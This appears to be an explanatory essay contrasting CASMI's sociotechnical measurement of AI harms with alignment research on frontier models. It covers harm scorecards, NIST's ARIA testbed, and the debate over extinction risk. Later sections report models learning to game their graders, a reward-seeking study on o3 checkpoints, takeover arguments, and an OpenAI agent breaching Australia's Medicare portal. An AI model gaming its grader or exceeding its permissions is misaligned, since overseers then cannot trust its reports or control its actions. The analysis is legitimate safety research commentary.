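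The privacy score also misses data that people don't know someone is keeping, because it records discomfort. Jenkins and Nericcio warn against relying on how people say they feel, since people get used to bad conditions, yet two of the three rows are based on such reports.

The method works better when the harms are of one kind. In another case study, a hospital compares two systems that detect diabetic eye disease. For each missed case, the patient loses 2 QALYs and the staff lose 6 hours, while a false alarm takes only 3 hours of staff time. Suppose, using invented error counts, that in 1,000 scans the first system misses 10 cases and raises 60 false alarms, while the second misses 20 and raises 20. The first system's errors lose 20 QALYs and 240 hours, and the second's lose 40 QALYs and 180 hours. Choosing the first would therefore save 20 years of healthy life and take 60 more hours of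 work, a choice most people could make without a theory of value.

Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common scale can rank them. Jenkins and Nericcio give the example of software that removes abusive comments, which might prevent suicides but also stifle political debate. They suggest that averaging over many people could help. Averaging does help account for the software's different effects on different people, but it doesn't determine how many silenced comments equal a life. They leave that weighing to a later stage outside the project, which would use a formal method for decisions with several criteria. They also accept that the final decision will always need judgment.

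They also warn that evaluators may measure what is easy to measure. In surveys, very poor people tend to name powerlessness, shame and humiliation as their main concerns, ahead of physical pain or material discomfort, but income is much easier to record. Averages can also hide who gets hurt. None of the three case studies breaks its numbers down by group, so a system that helped most people and harmed a minority could score well.

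Jenkins and Nericcio think a non-expert could complete a scorecard within a few hours, but they left trials with real products to future work, so this estimate is untested.

### The assumptions inside a measure

CASMI's *Workshop to Explore Safety Measurement in Artificial Intelligence* quotes Hammond describing the July 2023 meeting on measuring harm as the next step after the January workshop, which explored the notion of harm. Thirty-two people from universities, companies and government attended the July meeting. Abigail Jacobs, an information scientist at the University of Michigan who organized it with CASMI, argued that safety is "fundamentally a measurement problem" and that anyone who claims a system works should first state the assumptions they built into it.

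The sociologist Mona Sloane, then at New York University, applied this to hiring software. A conventional audit checks whether a product rejects more women than men. A product that ranks applicants by how they perform in neuroscience games could pass that check even if the games don't predict who will do the job well. Sloane wants auditors to first examine the assumption that the games are a suitable test. She worked on the hiring audit by Rhea and colleagues, and at the workshop she pointed out that psychologists dispute the concept of personality that the two products are supposed to measure.

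Remi Denton, a researcher at Google, was more concerned with who does the judging. CASMI's *Measuring Safety in Artificial Intelligence* describes two studies that Denton presented. In one, 56 people with disabilities talked with chatbots. When asked for a story about a disabled person completing a task, a chatbot wrote about a man with no legs who becomes a comedian and earns enough to buy two new legs. The participants found this style of storytelling tragic, extreme and unrealistic. In the other study, people who knew the cultures of Bangladesh, India and Pakistan found that image generators failed to recognize well-known folklore and produced Western images when asked for a genius at work.

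A filter that searched for insults would probably pass the story about the comedian, but the people the story describes noticed the problem at once. This is good evidence that the choice of judges affects how much harm an evaluation finds. Kuo, Halfaker and colleagues (2024) built *Wikibench* around this idea. The tool lets Wikipedia editors choose and label the examples used to test AI on their site, and discuss the ones they disagree about.

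This kind of work is slow, and CASMI's sponsor wanted something faster. In UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Sponsors Workshop on Measuring Safety in AI*, Jill Crisman, who led the institutes' digital safety work, says that "we desperately need automated measures" of problems including bias and human manipulation. Automation would make testing affordable for far more products, but the tests would still contain somebody's assumptions, without a panel of users to challenge them.

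### From a workshop to a federal test

In October 2023, CASMI held a two-day workshop in Washington with the Federation of American Scientists and TRAILS, a research institute on trustworthy AI. The workshop addressed a gap in the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, had published that January. One of the framework's functions, "measure", covers tracking risks, including a system's effects on society, but the framework leaves open how organizations should do this.

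Hammond wanted to go "beyond articulating harm to measuring harm", according to McCormick News' *Workshop to Explore Sociotechnical Standards to Better Manage AI Risks* (2023). Workshop participants worked on how to turn qualitative findings into scores, run experiments on applications, and document the results, and on what a testbed for people and AI together would need. In TRAILS's *Operationalizing the Measure Function of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the hosts say such workshops were helping NIST develop a standard method with human subjects.

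NIST has since built a testbed of that kind, called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Testers use scripted prompts to check whether each application does what its maker claims, "red teamers" try to make it misbehave, and ordinary users try to complete tasks with it.

CASMI and ARIA share some ideas and people, but it is unclear how much CASMI influenced ARIA's design. Reva Schwartz of NIST, who led the writing of ARIA's design document, spoke at CASMI's workshops in July 2023 and June 2024. The document also cites a 2021 paper on measurement that Jacobs co-wrote, but that paper came out before CASMI opened. NIST had already spent decades running shared tests of other technologies, such as speaker recognition.

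Five organizations submitted seven applications for the pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The three tasks are stand-ins for more serious risks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning a meal around someone's diet, and planning a trip. A chatbot that can avoid revealing a plot twist might also protect private records, though according to *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024), NIST still has to establish in each round of testing how well the stand-ins work.

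Annotators read 508 conversations and judged whether the application had broken its rules by revealing what it should withhold or withholding what it should reveal. This was hard even with plot spoilers and recipes. NIST (2025) reports that the annotators could not decide in 111 of 741 uncalibrated judgments. In the calibrated set, they found a violation in 49 of 267, or about 18%.

NIST then combines the annotators' labels with the testers' questionnaires into a risk score from 0 to 10. For each of the three types of test, it averages the annotators' score and the users' score, and it takes the highest average as the overall score. One television application scored 2.29 with scripted prompts and 3.55 with red teamers. With ordinary users, the annotators' score was 3.58 and the users' score was 5.00, so the application's overall score was the average of those two, 4.29.

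The users' score of 5.00 came from middling ratings. The typical user placed the application halfway between unhelpful and helpful, and was just as neutral about how complete and satisfying its answers were. The application scored 0, the best possible result, on whether it had revealed spoilers. The overall score of 4.29 is meant to cover validity and reliability, so it rightly includes those middling ratings, but reading it as the risk of a leak would be badly misleading.

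A meal planner had the opposite pattern. Its overall score of 6.30 came entirely from a test script about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, while tests with ordinary users gave 2.80. Under the worst-case rule, the user tests did not affect the overall score, even though the evaluation program was designed to find out what happens when people use AI.

NIST presents these scores as examples, warns against comparing them across applications, and plans to refine the weights and report uncertainty. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA is not a certification program, so it doesn't offer the kind of safety mark that CASMI's white paper described.

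### Imagined harms and reported harms

ARIA can only test existing applications for risks that someone has thought of. To find harms earlier, CASMI held a workshop with the Rockefeller Foundation in June 2024. Practitioners in medicine, law and journalism listed the benefits and harms they expected from AI, ranked them by impact, and wrote short scenarios with characters and settings. The subjects included tiered medical services, faulty training data, false news and lower-quality legal services. The groups also discussed how their professions track things that go wrong.

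CASMI's *AI Safety*, the report from that September, describes three results: lists of harms and benefits for each field, an outline of a plan for collecting and communicating harms, and a "validation" of the methods, especially the scenario writing. The next steps were to gather, curate, validate and analyze cases, and to write documents for particular fields and roles. The workshop lasted only two days, so "validation" can't mean that the scenarios came true. The lists also need checking. For instance, the report includes IBM Watson for Oncology among the medical benefits, saying it improves the effectiveness of cancer treatment, but gives no patient outcomes to support this.

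*My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) used scenarios on a larger scale, asking 106 US citizens to write short stories about how personal chatbots might benefit or harm individuals and society, and to explain how those effects related to their values. In a related study, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had the language model GPT-4 write pairs of stories, one set before and one after a European transparency rule took effect. According to CASMI's summary, 234 people then rated the stories for severity, plausibility, magnitude and the effect on vulnerable groups. These ratings measure what readers think of a story, so a rule could look effective in fiction but fail in practice because companies ignore it.

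The AI Incident Database, which Patrick Hall of George Washington University demonstrated at the June workshop, collects accounts of actual AI failures so that developers can avoid repeating them. The white paper relies on this database and a website that records deaths involving Tesla cars for the first two of its five steps. But Schwartz and colleagues warn that incident reports usually lack detail about how a harm happened and whom it affected.

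Reports also depend on someone noticing the harm. A car crash is hard to miss, but a woman rejected by a hiring system will rarely learn that it would have accepted a man with the same résumé. A database of reports will therefore tend to overrepresent crashes relative to discrimination. A list of crashes can show that driverless cars sometimes hurt people, but judging whether they do so more often than human drivers also requires the number of miles driven and comparable figures for human drivers.

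Stories and reports cannot replace measurement for finding out how common a harm is or whether a system is better than the one before it. Waymo could measure this because it counted its miles and had human drivers to compare with. It is much harder to find out whether a feed makes teenagers depressed, since almost every teenager uses one and the effect may take years to appear. For harms like that, a scenario may be the only warning that comes early enough to act on. It can also help researchers decide what to start recording before a product launches, while there are still people who don't use it.

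## How does this approach differ from alignment research on frontier models?

Alignment researchers also worry about harms that nobody has recorded yet, but they look for the cause in the model itself. They want models to pursue what developers or users intend. Much of their work concerns frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at the time) and the stronger models that may follow. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) treats the technical problem as giving AIs safe motivations. CASMI's researchers have mostly asked how a system's output affected people such as patients and job applicants.

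| | CASMI | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers study | A product in use, with its users and setting | A model, and the aims that training gives it |
| Where harm starts | Data, design choices, interfaces, scale of use | Training that rewards the wrong behavior, or people who misuse a capable model |
| What counts as evidence | Audits, user studies, recorded incidents | Experiments on models, tests for dangerous abilities, arguments about future models |
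| The remedy | Better data and design, audits, law | Better training, monitoring, limits on building or releasing models |

Suppose a company builds a hiring assistant on a frontier model. A researcher in CASMI's tradition would submit matching résumés from men and women, then watch how recruiters use the rankings. An alignment researcher would want to know whether the model cheats on its tests when it can avoid detection. The assistant could pass either check and fail the other, because a well-aligned model will still rank applicants badly if it relies on bad records, and a tool that treats everyone fairly today may run on a model that has learned to fool its graders.

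The two approaches overlap. CASMI funded the work on detecting unfamiliar inputs, which tested a language model without any users. But the priorities differ. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, focuses on "high-consequence, societal-scale risks", according to its *Research Projects*. It does conceptual as well as technical research, while CASMI discouraged theorists from applying in its 2022 call for proposals. The center also avoids work that makes models safer only by making them more capable in general.

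### Why Hammond puts present harms first

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement signed by many leading researchers. The statement, quoted in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as comparable risks.

Hammond responded on a Chicago radio show that month, and CASMI summarized his position in a headline as the need to focus on current risks. In June he told Scripps News that the idea of AI wiping out humanity was "shockingly overly dramatic" and a "distraction", as 10News reported. In October, CBS News ran an interview under a headline that called most AI-domination scenarios "quite stupid".

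Hammond gave his reasons in the Scripps interview. Some systems are biased, some are addictive or cause depression, and some persuade people to do things they don't want to do. He thought researchers understood these harms "really well", but no one was acting on them. Companies would not reveal how they trained their systems or how they decided what to keep from users. He said technology executives were asking for regulation but not doing what it should require of them.

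Einarsson and colleagues, including Hammond, had made a stronger claim in their May 2023 white paper, that nobody could prevent harm from future systems without first remedying the harm from existing ones. This is plausible for hiring software, since a company that can't find the bias in this year's product probably won't find it in next year's. It is much less plausible for loss of control over AI. Making social media less addictive would do a lot of good, but it would teach engineers little about whether a model behaves differently when nobody is watching.

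President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is some evidence against the charge of distraction. CASMI quotes Hammond as saying the order was about "how we can improve things" and about federal agencies taking charge of problem areas. The philosopher Seth Lazar thought the order took an existential-risk approach, which he hoped might calm the conflict between factions, according to *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024). If both were right, the order served both concerns.

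Researchers' time and money are harder to share. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) makes the more careful case that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but more urgent harms should come first because resources are limited. That argument depends on the extreme risks being distant.

By fall 2025, Hammond was talking less about regulation and more about how people use AI. *Riding the AI Wave* (Morris, 2025) quotes him as saying that it is impossible to build a system without bias, and that the most important thing is to understand how people will use it. He worries that a system that is great at answering questions will leave its users worse at answering them. The profile's examples of everyday harm include medical dictation software that adds false details to patients' records and police reports that repeat the bias of older reports.

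Hammond also told Morris that chatbots "aren't reasoning" and "just hold words together". In October 2024, one of his own commentaries for CASMI had run under a headline claim that a new OpenAI model bridged the gap between conversation and reasoning. The difference matters to the question of AI takeover, because a machine that only holds words together seems unlikely to be capable of it.

Hammond's colleague Dan Linna, who directs Northwestern's law and technology initiatives, has taken a similar position. The two briefed Illinois legislators in February 2024, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Engaging with Lawmakers, Business Leaders to Promote AI Safety*. In ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* (2026), Linna says that most experts think a truly threatening AI is "many breakthroughs away", and that a pause in development would delay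 other breakthroughs. He was not speaking for CASMI, and he offered no survey to support the claim about most experts. Hank Hoffmann, who chairs computer science at the University of Chicago, agreed with Linna about extinction but saw a benefit in slowing down, because he wanted time to work out what to do when AI writes software faster than people can check it.

### Harms without a record

A method that learns from recorded harms will be weak against harms that have no precedent. Einarsson and colleagues largely concede this, writing that frameworks built on past failures would help developers avoid repeating them but "wouldn't prevent development of novel harmful AI systems".

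The proposed catalog of harms can help auditors find known kinds of harm in new kinds of products. For example, an auditor who knows about bias against women can look for it in software that didn't exist when she trained. The catalog doesn't help with a new kind of harm, or with one whose first case is so severe that nobody can record it.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks such a case may be close. In November 2026, he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). His worry starts with how companies train models. A grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If the model can earn that score by fooling the grader, training strengthens that behavior too, and Christiano thinks models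 are already learning to game the grading. The argument usually continues that a sufficiently capable system of this kind would do best by taking control of the grader.

In 2023 Hammond complained that people were "being distracted by the long-term". Christiano's warning changes this argument about priorities, because if his estimate of three years is even roughly right, a takeover is no longer a long-term problem. But that is one expert's estimate, and the warning doesn't prove that a takeover is likely.

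By then the subject had also become mainstream. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers warned publicly in September 2026 that rogue superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who studies AI as an economic and social phenomenon, is skeptical of such warnings. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he calls superintelligence a science-fiction term and says that many of the young people sounding the alarm are naive and have never built real products. This may be fair to some of them, but it doesn't apply to Christiano, who helped develop the training methods he is worried about.

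A better sociotechnical response is that testing a model alone misses much of the danger. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examines the first version of Anthropic's policy for deciding when a model needs stricter safeguards. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so the policy infers it from evidence such as a model's score on weapons-related tests. Kasirzadeh therefore asks what auditors asked about the personality scores, which is whether the measure captures what it should and whether different evaluators would get the same answer.

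She finds several gaps. The policy defined a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model", which leaves out an arms race that AI sets off or a slow collapse of trust in institutions. It rated models one at a time, though an attacker might combine several that are each safe enough alone. Red teaming covers only the inputs that testers think to try, and real users will try others. Anthropic has since revised the policy, but these difficulties apply to any test of a model before release.

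If tests of models miss the ways people combine and use them, a model that passes may be more dangerous than it looks, so none of this is a reason to worry less about takeover. Kasirzadeh's argument supports adding studies of real use to alignment research, but not the view that catastrophic risk is a distraction.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

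The case has features of both approaches. It was a real incident with a date and a victim, which is the kind of evidence CASMI uses. But a general-purpose agent did the damage, rather than a badly chosen proxy for patients' health or a misleading screen for doctors. Whether such an agent will respect a boundary is a typical alignment question.

Beforehand, an alignment researcher would have tested whether the agent stays within its permissions when exceeding them would help it finish a task, and whether more training improves or worsens this behavior. An evaluator using CASMI's framework would have examined the agent's surroundings, including what it could reach, who was watching, and whether they could tell when something had gone wrong. Judging the agent by its domain's goals and values would have been harder. Confidentiality is an obvious value in health insurance, but the evaluator would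 have had to guess that a general-purpose agent would end up in an Australian health portal.

The delay until September is a different kind of failure. Testing the model could not have revealed it, because it concerns who must tell which government and how soon, a question for someone who studies institutions.

The two camps would also disagree about how serious the breach was. An incident with minor direct effects ranks low on the white paper's chart of severity against scale. An alignment researcher would care less about the damage than about what the agent would and could do, since a more capable agent with the same tendency could do far worse. The alignment view seems right here, because the chart measures harm already done and the breach matters mainly as a warning. The breach also makes Hammond's description of chatbots look dated, because "holding words together" poorly describes what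 the agent did.

One method from older industries could have covered both sets of questions. At a workshop at Stanford in November 2023, Shalaleh Rismani of the research institute Mila presented System Theoretic Process Analysis, a way of finding hazards before they cause accidents. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid, such as the exposure of patients' records, then maps who or what controls each part of the system, looks for control actions that would be unsafe, and works out how each could lead to a loss. The map would include both an agent and the staff who supervise it. The method assumes that the analyst knows which losses matter and has some control over the system. In their report on the workshop, Valenzuela and Harding note that it may not work well for chatbots, because their inputs and outputs are so open-ended. An agent that can go almost anywhere online is at least as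 hard to analyze.

### A training reward is also a proxy

The two fields share at least one technical problem. Højmark and colleagues (2026), a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether training teaches models to please their grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. The study covered only one run of one model, and finished products may behave differently because the run had no safety training.

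A reward is a measurable stand-in for what developers want, much as cost is for health in the hospital example. This comparison is an interpretation, not a finding of either project. The equation Guerdan and colleagues used for the hospital shows where the two cases differ.

Suppose that a grader passes 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, and that 60% of a model's answers are good. (These numbers are invented.) The pass rate is

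0.90 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.56

Now suppose that further training teaches the model to make bad answers look good, so that the grader passes half of them. The model is no better than before, but its pass rate rises:

0.90 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.74

A developer who corrects for the grader's original error rates will calculate that (0.74 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 81%, of the answers are good, when the true figure is still 60%. Patients don't change their medical spending to influence a hospital's software, so the cost proxy's error rates may stay stable long enough to be estimated. But training rewards a model for answers the grader wrongly accepts, so the correction goes out of date as the model learns.

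Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, used a related result at the Stanford workshop to argue that more people should have a say in how AI develops. He and Simon Zhuang had shown that a system that optimizes only some of the things a person cares about can eventually leave her arbitrarily badly off, because it sacrifices the others to get more of the ones it optimizes. The same mathematics applies when those things matter to different people.

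For example, a feed might have 12 units of space for news, sport and local notices, each of which matters to one group of users. If each group's benefit is the natural logarithm of its space, 4 units each gives every group a benefit of about 1.39. If the developers forget the people who need local notices and optimize for the other two groups, the feed will keep shrinking the notices. When the notices are down to 0.01 units, the other groups' benefits have risen to about 1.79 each and the forgotten group's has fallen to about −4.61. The total has dropped from about 4.16 to −1.02, even though the developers' measure has gone up. The loss grows without limit as the space for notices approaches zero.

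So the people left out of the measure end up worse off than before. Workshop participants pointed out that the result assumes the features are independent, and real features often aren't. If sports fans also read the local notices, optimizing for sports fans would protect some of the space for those notices.

### Work the two fields have done together

The Stanford workshop brought alignment researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability. Much of the discussion concerned reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped pioneer. In this technique, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the first model toward outputs that the second rates highly. This uses a prediction of the raters' preferences as a proxy for everyone's preferences.

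Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind tried changing who does the rating. They held focus groups with women, African Americans, Latinos and Southeast Asian Americans, and turned the discussions into rules for a model to follow. These rules differed in important ways from the ones developers wrote. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented a project in which a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on a model's principles. A model trained on the public's principles performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's and showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

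Valenzuela and Harding also record doubts about both projects. The companies still ran the process, and a rule that keeps only principles with broad support could favor the majority. Many participants thought that feedback training comes too late, after a model has absorbed its biases. The projects show that researchers can study the sociotechnical question of who decides through experiments on a frontier model. But they don't address Christiano's worry, because a model can game a grader that represents the whole population as easily as one that represents a few engineers.

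In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) propose ways to bring the study of people and institutions into AI safety research. They accept that researchers disagree about priorities and solutions, and look for work that would be useful to several camps. The group includes Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, both known for alignment research, and Nathan Lambert, who at Stanford had criticized the assumptions behind human-feedback training.

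Krueger also spent six months helping to set up the UK's AI Safety Institute. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he told Mattila that he believes human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Hammond and Krueger both think that researchers must study AI together with the society around it, but they disagree sharply about extinction, so a sociotechnical approach evidently doesn't commit anyone to a low estimate of the risk.
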